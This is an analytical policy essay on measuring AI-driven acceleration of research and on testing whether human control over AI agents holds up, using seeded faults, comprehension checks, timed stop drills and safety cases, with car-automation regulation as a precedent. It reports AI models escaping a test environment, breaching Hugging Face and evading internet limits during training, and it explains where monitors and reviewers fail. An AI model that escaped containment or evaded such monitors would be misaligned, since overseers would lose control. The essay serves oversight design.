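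Even the cause of the faster pace is in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, while Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a public body that could keep them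 confidential.

### OpenAI's proposal for measuring it

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the US testing centre, CAISI, make measuring recursive self-improvement an urgent priority. CAISI would develop methods and indicators with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and private assessors it certified would periodically check those measurements using CAISI's methods.

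Companies above specified capability thresholds would have to undergo these assessments, which would also cover security, internal monitoring and powerful models in internal use. The assessments would follow a timetable, because OpenAI thinks testing models only at release may not show how capabilities develop between releases. CAISI would use the findings to advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace.

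Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that a duty to monitor something undefined can't bind anyone. Under OpenAI's plan, the companies being measured would also help write the measurement method. Khan points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

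The lack of an agreed measure has become a weaker reason to wait since June because OpenAI and METR have published figures. The figures aren't comparable between companies, but the body could require each developer to file the same raw data, such as success rates by task length and benchmark scores for unreleased models, in a fixed format, and work out a single index later. The worry about companies' influence is harder to answer because they have much of the expertise. Publishing the method and inviting outside criticism would help.

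### Internal deployment and the people watching it

Developers can have better models in internal use than any they have released. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October. According to Rodriguez, all three were better than any model the public had seen. A body that tracked only released models could therefore learn about the best models months late.

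OpenAI's figures show how fast internal use can grow. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, which was 62% more than in September. The tenth of researchers who used the most each used at least $23,000 worth a day. But spending depends on prices and on which model people choose, and it doesn't measure what the agents are allowed to access or change. The body should also ask each company when each model entered internal use, who can use it, which safeguards are switched off, and whether it can change the company's own training code or monitoring systems.

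Developers do not appear to publish how many people supervise this activity, but an experiment reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* suggests how thin supervision can become. One Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, and the model coordinated over 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days. If 100 of them were running at any moment and the engineer watched for eight hours a day, each hour of agent work would have received 12 seconds of human attention on average. That may be fine for a prototype built from scratch, but it would be reckless for a bank's payment system.

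At OpenAI, the working weeks staff devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, while the median researcher's use of agents rose by 62% in a single month. This is only a rough comparison of oversight with agent use, because safety researchers are not the same as supervisors. A better indicator would be hours of human review per thousand agent actions, reported separately for actions that people can't undo. That measure would still count an exhausted reviewer's hour the same as an alert one's, so the body must also test oversight directly.

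### How often to look

A measure that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between reviews *T* months apart. If *d* = 4, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. On the newest estimate of its doubling time, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year.

| Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth between yearly reviews | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
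|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months (METR, trend since 2023) | 6.9× | 2.6× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 4 months (round figure) | 8× | 2.8× | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10× | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| 2.9 months (METR, trend since 2024) | 18× | 4.2× | 2.0× | 1.3× |

To keep the horizon from more than doubling between reviews, a body would have to review it at least every *d* months, so quarterly reviews are about right on the newest estimate. If agent use at OpenAI kept growing by 62% a month, it would rise more than fourfold in a quarter, and the body would need to check it more often. But one month of data is too little to establish a trend.

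Measurement also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and its work at Anthropic took 11 weeks. If a quarterly review relied on an 11-week investigation, the data would be about five and a half months old by the time the next report appeared, and the horizon could have nearly tripled. The body could reduce the delay by having developers file routine figures automatically and by requiring an extra report whenever a much stronger model enters internal use. It could then carry out slow, detailed investigations once a year.

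### A model from fertility treatment

Numbers cover only what someone has already thought to measure. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991, also looks for new developments through its Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee, a standing committee of Authority members and outside experts. Each year staff collect possible topics from journals, conferences and an international panel of specialists. They give priority to topics within the HFEA's remit that are feasible, could reach clinics in two or three years, would attract many patients or would raise ethical concerns. The committee examines the evidence on these topics and advises the Authority, which can then change its guidance to clinics or its information for patients.

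The committee can't change the law, and the HFEA's statute has fallen behind the science before. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 the birth of Dolly the sheep showed that scientists could create a mammal embryo without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. The High Court ruled in November 2001 that human embryos made in this way fell outside the Act, which left them unregulated. Less than three weeks later, Parliament banned placing one in a womb. Higher courts then reversed the ruling, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that the Act did cover such embryos. The HFEA kept its remit because judges interpreted the definition in light of the Act's purpose.

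Legislators handled mitochondrial donation better. This technique replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, so that a mother does not pass on a disease. A 2008 amendment allowed ministers to permit it through regulations instead of a new Act. Parliament approved the regulations in 2015, after an expert panel convened by the HFEA reviewed the evidence three times. The HFEA still has to approve each patient's treatment. In 2023 it asked for a law that could adapt more easily to new science.

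An AI body could use a similar committee and similar legal flexibility. Parliament could fix the purpose of the law, such as keeping AI systems under effective human control, and leave technical definitions to regulations that it votes on. The committee should also look at where people have come to depend on AI. For example, *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) calls for people throughout the nuclear industry to declare their use of AI, because existing uses are poorly documented. The HFEA's timescale would be too long for AI. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow between a hundredfold and a thousandfold in two to three years. That extrapolation is too long to rely on, but a committee for AI would probably have to look months ahead and meet at least quarterly.

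### Turning an indicator into a trigger

An indicator becomes a trigger when a rule ties an action to a particular reading and gives someone the authority to declare that a company has reached it. For example, Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Rodriguez explains that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

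It has been hard to agree on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company said in August that it had not, and in November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Anthropic also has a lower, early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed this lower threshold, and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

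Part of the difficulty is statistical uncertainty. The estimated speed-up is 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below a threshold of 2. A company that judges itself has a reason to wait for a clearer result. A public rule could instead treat the threshold as reached once the interval includes it, unless the developer shows otherwise. This would cause some false alarms, so it suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring, better than a ban.

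Triggers also need a margin, since the indicator keeps rising while officials measure it and companies respond. If a safeguard must be in place by level *X*, the warning should come at

*X* / 2^((*T* + *L* + *A*)/*d*)

where *T* is the time between reviews, *L* the time measurement takes and *A* the time needed to act, all in months. Suppose a country wants stronger safeguards before AI can finish tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. With quarterly reviews, two and a half months to measure and three to act, the warning level would be about 31 hours. Models that can finish a week's work have already passed it. The month is only an illustration, and there is no good evidence yet for any particular line.

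Existing laws mostly use training compute and revenue to decide which companies they cover. With a compute threshold, a developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross it. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main thresholds, including the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ in a revoked US order, don't count the computing power used when a model is run. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10²⁶ operations in training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation on each answer, which would put it below both thresholds.

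A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies the cost of audits. But a well-funded company could have little revenue and still run a very capable model internally. Capability thresholds track the actual concern most closely, but capability can be measured only once the model exists, and any errors in the test carry over into the result.

Each measure suits a different purpose. Compute can determine which companies must register and supply data before training, and capability can determine which safeguards they need. Revenue can determine who pays for expensive duties such as yearly audits. Low revenue should not exempt a company whose model has passed a capability threshold, so the government may need to pay for some small companies' assessments. Otherwise, the cost of audits and evaluations could become a barrier to start-ups entering the field, as Khan warns of OpenAI's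 plan.

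## How can anyone test whether human control is still sufficient?

To find out whether the people watching a company's agents would catch a serious mistake, the body has to stage mistakes that do no damage and record what those people do. The body can't learn this from knowing exactly how many agents and watchers there are. It needs to test noticing, understanding, deciding and acting in time separately, because an organisation can do three of them well and still lose control by failing at the fourth.

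Something like this happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when a model in training got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI blamed confusion over whether to stop it, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reported.

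### Seeded faults

To test whether supervisors notice faults, an examiner plants realistic but harmless ones in the work they review, without telling them when, and counts how many they find. For the research head whose agent handles her correspondence, the fault might be a reply to a journalist with an unpublished draft attached. The mail server is set to block that reply. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags, and managers see how many each screener finds.

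Reviewers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If they find 45 of 50 planted faults and 18 real ones, they are probably catching about 90% of the real ones too. That would mean there were about 20 real faults, of which about two remain. This estimate is too low if planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

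Examiners also have to keep the planted faults rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for targets in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An examiner who plants a fault in every second log will therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch rarer faults. But rare faults make the test longer. At one fault per thousand actions, reviewers have to check 100,000 actions to cover a hundred faults.

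Supervisors also notice less when software is supposed to alert them, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit and gave some of the students an automated aid. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two thirds of the time.

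Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from AI, but not enough to be relied on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A test of human supervisors should therefore leave their AI software switched on and include cases in which it is wrong.

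Developers can also replay recordings of past incidents to test their monitoring. OpenAI did this with its July incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. In another replay, of misbehaviour during internal use, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything the new ones missed to be low in severity.

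Replays usefully draw on real behaviour, but the company has already studied those incidents and designed its safeguards with them in mind. In these cases it also judged the results itself. An outside examiner should have its own set of faults to test with, keep them secret and change them often. Secrecy probably helps, though it doesn't solve everything. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers, evaluators and customers. In the simulation, keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between a model's scores and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few.

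### Comprehension checks

A supervisor can spot an odd action without knowing what it means. Aviation researchers test pilots' understanding with a method that the engineer Mica Endsley developed. They freeze a flight simulator at a random moment, blank the screens and ask the pilot what is going on. An examiner could pause an AI agent in the same way and ask its supervisor what the agent is doing, why it took the last step, what it will do next and what it would leave half-finished if it stopped now.

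The examiner should mark the answers against the full record, not the agent's own summary. Otherwise a supervisor could pass by repeating an incorrect summary.

Predicting the next step is the hardest question to bluff, provided the examiner allows for lucky guesses. Suppose the correspondence agent files 80% of messages without replying. Someone who always predicts "file" will be right 80% of the time and understand nothing. If *a* is the supervisor's accuracy and *b* the accuracy of always naming the commonest action, a fairer score is

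(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A supervisor who is right 85% of the time scores only 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement over guessing.

People can finish a piece of work with AI and still not understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. The study was about learning, so it is only indirect evidence on supervision. Still, a finished task is probably not proof that a company's staff understood the work.

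How well supervisors understand a model also depends on how much it reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and the body could require every developer to report it. If monitorability fell from one model to the next, the same supervisors would understand less of what the new model was doing.

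### Decisions under a real workload

To test how well supervisors make decisions, the examiner gives them their normal queue at its normal speed and includes some cases they should stop. Most cases should be ones they should allow, because a supervisor who stops everything catches every fault but makes the agent useless. The examiner measures both the share of bad actions stopped and the share of good actions stopped by mistake, because neither figure means much without the other.

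Test results can depend heavily on when in a session people are tested. In Anthropic's experiment with its programming agent, the refusal rate fell so far over a session that an examiner who tested people only at the start would have overestimated their later performance more than threefold. Assumptions about how people will perform can't replace a test, because they may be wrong, as Boeing's were about how quickly pilots would react in the 737 MAX.

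Supervisors also need a reason to overrule the system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, by Gaudeul and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between job or loan applicants with the help of AI recommendations. Some got recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow them. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so training them to notice bias would not have been enough. The researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override the system.

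The examiner should also ask who may stop the system without permission, and run a drill to see whether they do. A reviewer on a night shift may hesitate to halt an expensive training run if the last person who did so for a false alarm got into trouble, and that hesitation is hard to detect from a written policy.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. It concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable by adding a human who can't correct them. Most of the research behind this conclusion was on software that advises a person on each decision. An agent acts by itself unless someone intervenes, so the findings may not fully apply to agents. The Anthropic experiment did involve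 an agent, and it gave no sign that supervision gets easier.

### Timed stop drills

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. The company says that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop the job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone stops the job, Control Room refuses permission. The delay arises because the system stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests.

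The design is sensible because it works even if the job's own code ignores the order. The claim is also an unusually good one for an outsider to check, because it specifies a start, a finish and the time between them, and one slower stop would refute it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent results, or figures on how often it has used the system and how many stops were false alarms.

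An examiner could check the 35 seconds in an afternoon by stopping a few jobs with a stopwatch running. A drill that tested human control would have to include more:

- The examiner chooses the job and the hour, including nights and weekends, and doesn't warn the staff on duty.
- The clock starts when the staged fault occurs. The examiner records separately when the alert appears, when a person opens it, when someone decides, when Control Room gets the order and when the last output arrives.
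- Some drills take place at the busiest times, because the delay comes from the volume of traffic.
- Some rely on the automated monitor to give the order, and others require a person to give it.
- The examiner checks what continues after the model stops, and who can start the job again.
- In some drills, Control Room itself fails.

Stopping a model takes much longer when measured from the fault. In September, up to 15 minutes passed before the alert and about 150 minutes after it. The 35 seconds for the stop itself is roughly 0.4% of that total. OpenAI's rules would not have guaranteed a quick stop either. In August, OpenAI said that it expected teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. With 15 minutes to the alert, 30 for the decision and 35 seconds for the stop, a model could continue for about 46 minutes without anyone breaking the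 rules. A stop at that point would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it would come far too late to prevent a file from leaking.

The check on what continues matters because Control Room cuts off only the model, not the whole job. The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). A program that the model had already written and started might carry on, and nobody can recall an email that the model has already sent. The examiner could have the test job start a harmless program that writes the time to a file every second, then look at the last entry to see whether the program kept running after the cutoff.

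OpenAI says that if Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests until it recovers. In November this protection covered research on frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also keeps checking for models started outside the system. An outside examiner would need to repeat that search, because Control Room can't stop jobs that aren't connected to it.

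A good result inside OpenAI also would not show how quickly its customers can stop their agents. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models it offers to the public. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, shows that protection depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI can automatically block an agent for some requests but only sends an alert for others, and the monitoring system does not cover one of its interfaces. A bank that builds an agent on an OpenAI model would therefore need to run its own drills.

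OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, already included "safety drills" to test how the company would handle an emergency. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted this with approval.

### How many drills are enough

One successful drill proves little. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* drills in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

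*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and it is accurate enough once *n* is above about 30.

| Drills in a row without a failure | Failure rate is below | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 months |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 6 years |
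| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

One failure in 60 drills would raise the limit from 4.9% to just under 8%. The rule also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. Sixty stops of the same job on the same afternoon, with the same person on duty, are closer to one drill than to sixty. After a major change to the system, the count has to start again.

Given these numbers, it is better to test the machinery and the people separately. A script can stop 3,000 test jobs in a day or two and show whether the 35-second figure holds under different loads. Drills that involve people are slow and disruptive, and they lose their value if staff come to expect them, so a company might manage 60 in a year across all its teams. If the staff passed every drill, the body could be fairly sure that they fail less than one time in twenty, which is not very reassuring for a system that could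 cause a disaster.

Rare behaviour by the model itself is even harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something dangerous less than once in a million actions, testers would need to observe three million representative actions without seeing it once.

### The share of harmful actions caught

The body can combine the test results into one figure. Let *r* be the share of actions that somebody reviews, *d* the chance that a reviewer spots a harmful one, and *s* the chance that the stop comes in time. If reviewers pick actions at random, the share of harmful actions caught is

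*r* × *d* × *s*

Seeded faults measure *d*. Drills measure *s*, the share of cases in which people decide and stop the system before the harm is done. Suppose *d* is 0.9, *s* is 0.8, and the staff review half of all actions, so *r* is 0.5. They catch 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%, of the harmful ones. If activity then rises tenfold and the staff stays the same, *r* drops to 0.05 and the share caught drops to 3.6%, even though the model is unchanged. About fifteen times as many harmful actions get through, because there are ten times as many and a larger share escapes.

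A better stop button would barely help at that point. Raising *s* from 0.8 to a perfect 1 would lift the share caught from 3.6% to 4.5%. The body should find out which of the three numbers is lowest before it tells a company what to fix.

Activity can grow quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. If a company relied on a fixed number of human reviewers and the share they caught began at 36%, even a fourfold rise in activity would cut it to 9%.

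Alongside human reviewers, OpenAI uses software to monitor all its frontier training runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex. In August it estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Software monitoring grows with the activity, so *r* can stay close to 1 and *d* becomes the main concern. If the software flags 80% of harmful actions, people recognise 90% of those as real and 80% of the interventions come in time, the company stops about 58% of harmful actions.

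But the software also raises false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers then see 125 false alarms for every real one, the situation in which Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed the most. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults in a test full of faults may do much worse on such a queue. The body should therefore measure *d* on the queue that reviewers work through in practice.

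### Safety cases

Test results need an argument to connect them to a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Nuclear, aviation and car companies use safety cases, and Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

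A safety case for human control might begin with the claim that staff can stop a certain model before it does serious harm in internal research. Its writers would break this down into smaller claims that someone can test:

1. The monitors flag a dangerous action within 15 minutes.
2. A person with the authority to stop the job decides within 30 minutes of the alert.
3. The stop takes effect within 35 seconds.
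4. The model can't do serious harm in the roughly 46 minutes that this adds up to.

Seeded faults and drills can support the claims about people and machinery. The claim about the model is the hardest to support, because it depends on what the model can do and access, and a stronger model could suddenly make it false.

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It approves these cases itself, though an internal advisory group may review them and a committee of its foundation's board provides oversight. After the September incident, OpenAI said it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded (statement reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). Monitoring did detect the attempt, but the model had reached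 the internet and the run continued for hours.

Because the assumptions were written down, OpenAI could see which one had failed, and it paused other work that might depend on it. But nobody had found the gap beforehand, and the people who write a safety case have reason to want it to succeed. Britain's air force learned this from the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. Those who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

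Safety cases for AI are also less developed than those for aircraft. In The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Verma and Williams found little work on safety cases for AI in high-hazard industries, and the examples they cite concern hypothetical systems. They expect nuclear regulators' demand for certainty to be a particular problem.

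### Who has to prove what

A system that nobody has tested stays in use if the body has to show that human control is inadequate. Putting the burden of proof on the developer instead keeps the system out of use until the developer shows that control is sufficient.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden on developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, similarly wrote that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems that go further beyond human abilities. Their first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal may still be right, but OpenAI has a commercial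 interest in it. The company said its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and a common standard would place its rivals under the same constraint.

Green wants a similar rule for governments. An agency that plans to use an algorithm would first have to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and then get public approval.

A practical reason to put the burden on developers is that they have the models, the logs and the staff, so they can produce the evidence far more cheaply than an outsider can. The main objection is that nobody can prove a system completely safe, so a cautious official could always ask for one more test. Small companies would suffer most, because they can't spread the cost of testing over many customers.

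The body could answer the objection by saying in advance what counts as enough. It might require 60 unannounced drills in a row without a failure, and a catch rate above a stated level on faults planted by an outsider. Once a developer met those terms, the body would need new evidence to demand more. The terms should depend on what could go wrong. Sixty drills would be too many for an agent that answers a professor's letters, and probably too few for a frontier model that can change its developer's own monitoring systems.

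### Whether the science is ready

Some people think it is too early for any of this. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy researchers, favour an oversight body for frontier AI but concede in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once models reach the top of them. Test results often come without a margin of error, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes.

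OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes other limits. Serious failures may be too rare to show up in ordinary use, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. A model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that the body should certify processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a given day. It should also say that its early findings are provisional, and revise its methods regularly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a similar argument about companies' own safety commitments. He argued that a mature science could take decades, so companies should start with rough practices and improve them, as they do with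 their products. In his view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its rules than to complain that the first version lacks rigour.

Certifying processes has a weakness, because a company can follow a well-documented process that doesn't work. The Nimrod had a safety case, and OpenAI had a rule about pausing within 30 minutes. So the body should certify only processes that produce results it can check. For example, a company might plant faults every week and send the body every result, including the bad ones.

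The objection is also much stronger for tests of models than for tests of people and machinery. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a model will pursue the aims its developers intend. But measuring how long it takes to stop a system needs no new science, and airports have for years tested screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. The body could begin with people and machinery while research on models continues.

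Good results from these tests become outdated. A company that passed in January with one reviewer for every thousand actions should be tested again in June if each reviewer now has four thousand. A certificate should lapse when the company starts using a much stronger model or when activity per reviewer has doubled, since by then *r* may have halved.

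## How have car regulators judged whether a human driver is still in control?

Millions of drivers already supervise software that does most of the driving, so car regulators have had to judge whether those drivers are still in control. The American safety agency took more than two years to find that Tesla's checks on its drivers were too weak, and then doubted that Tesla's fix had worked. California licenses driverless cars in stages, and Britain has passed a law on when a driver may stop watching the road.

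### The levels of driving automation

Regulators in most countries use a scale from the engineering association SAE International.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who deals with trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
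| 4 | Drives in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3, although national law decides who is liable for a crash. The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to watch the road the whole time, even if the car drives for an hour without a mistake. The level depends on who has the job of watching, which the manufacturer largely decides, so it is a poor guide to how capable the car is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles city streets and junctions but remains at Level 2 because Tesla requires the driver to supervise it.

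Level 3 is awkward because the driver may look away but must resume driving when prompted. A UN regulation for one Level 3 motorway system normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop. Few people have used Level 3. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the only system above Level 2 available to American consumers was one from Mercedes, on certain roads in California and Nevada.

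### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars before sale, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. No federal standard specified how attentive a Level 2 driver must be, so NHTSA had to treat a weak check on the driver's attention as a defect in the car.

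NHTSA's first verdict on Autosteer was a mistake. In January 2017 the agency announced that the rate of crashes serious enough to set off the airbags had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla added the feature. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* describes how outside researchers sued for the data, repeated the analysis and found the conclusion unfounded. The mileage figures were not good enough to calculate crashes per mile.

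NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had found that drivers could have seen the emergency scene about eight seconds before impact on average, and that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact (NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*). A driver who waited for Autopilot to hand back control therefore had no time to respond.

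The agency then widened its work to 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 fell into these groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
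- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident and the car drifted off the road.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

The most useful analysis for studying supervision measured how long the driver could have seen the danger. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports this for the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

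These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. At the time, the checks relied mainly on force applied to the steering wheel, which a driver can supply by resting a hand on it while looking at a phone. The seconds of warning that drivers left unused were a much better measure of their attention.

NHTSA also compared Tesla with other manufacturers and found it an outlier, because Autopilot was easy to turn on and did a lot but had weak checks on the driver. In the other cars that the agency tested, a driver could nudge the wheel and the steering assistance would pause, then resume. In a Tesla the wheel resisted, and a firm enough push cancelled Autosteer while cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 accidental cancellations that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 ended in a crash within five seconds. The design therefore discouraged people from taking part in the driving, and could leave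 those who did unsure what they were now responsible for. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" added to the problem.

NHTSA studied crashes, so it could not count how often a driver noticed a hazard and stepped in. It also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports only of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. The findings are good evidence that Tesla's checks failed to keep many drivers attentive, but they do not establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA did not need to establish that to find a defect.

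### The recall, and whether it worked

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The remedy, an over-the-air software update, made visual alerts more prominent, simplified turning Autosteer on and off, added checks on the driver, and suspended Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

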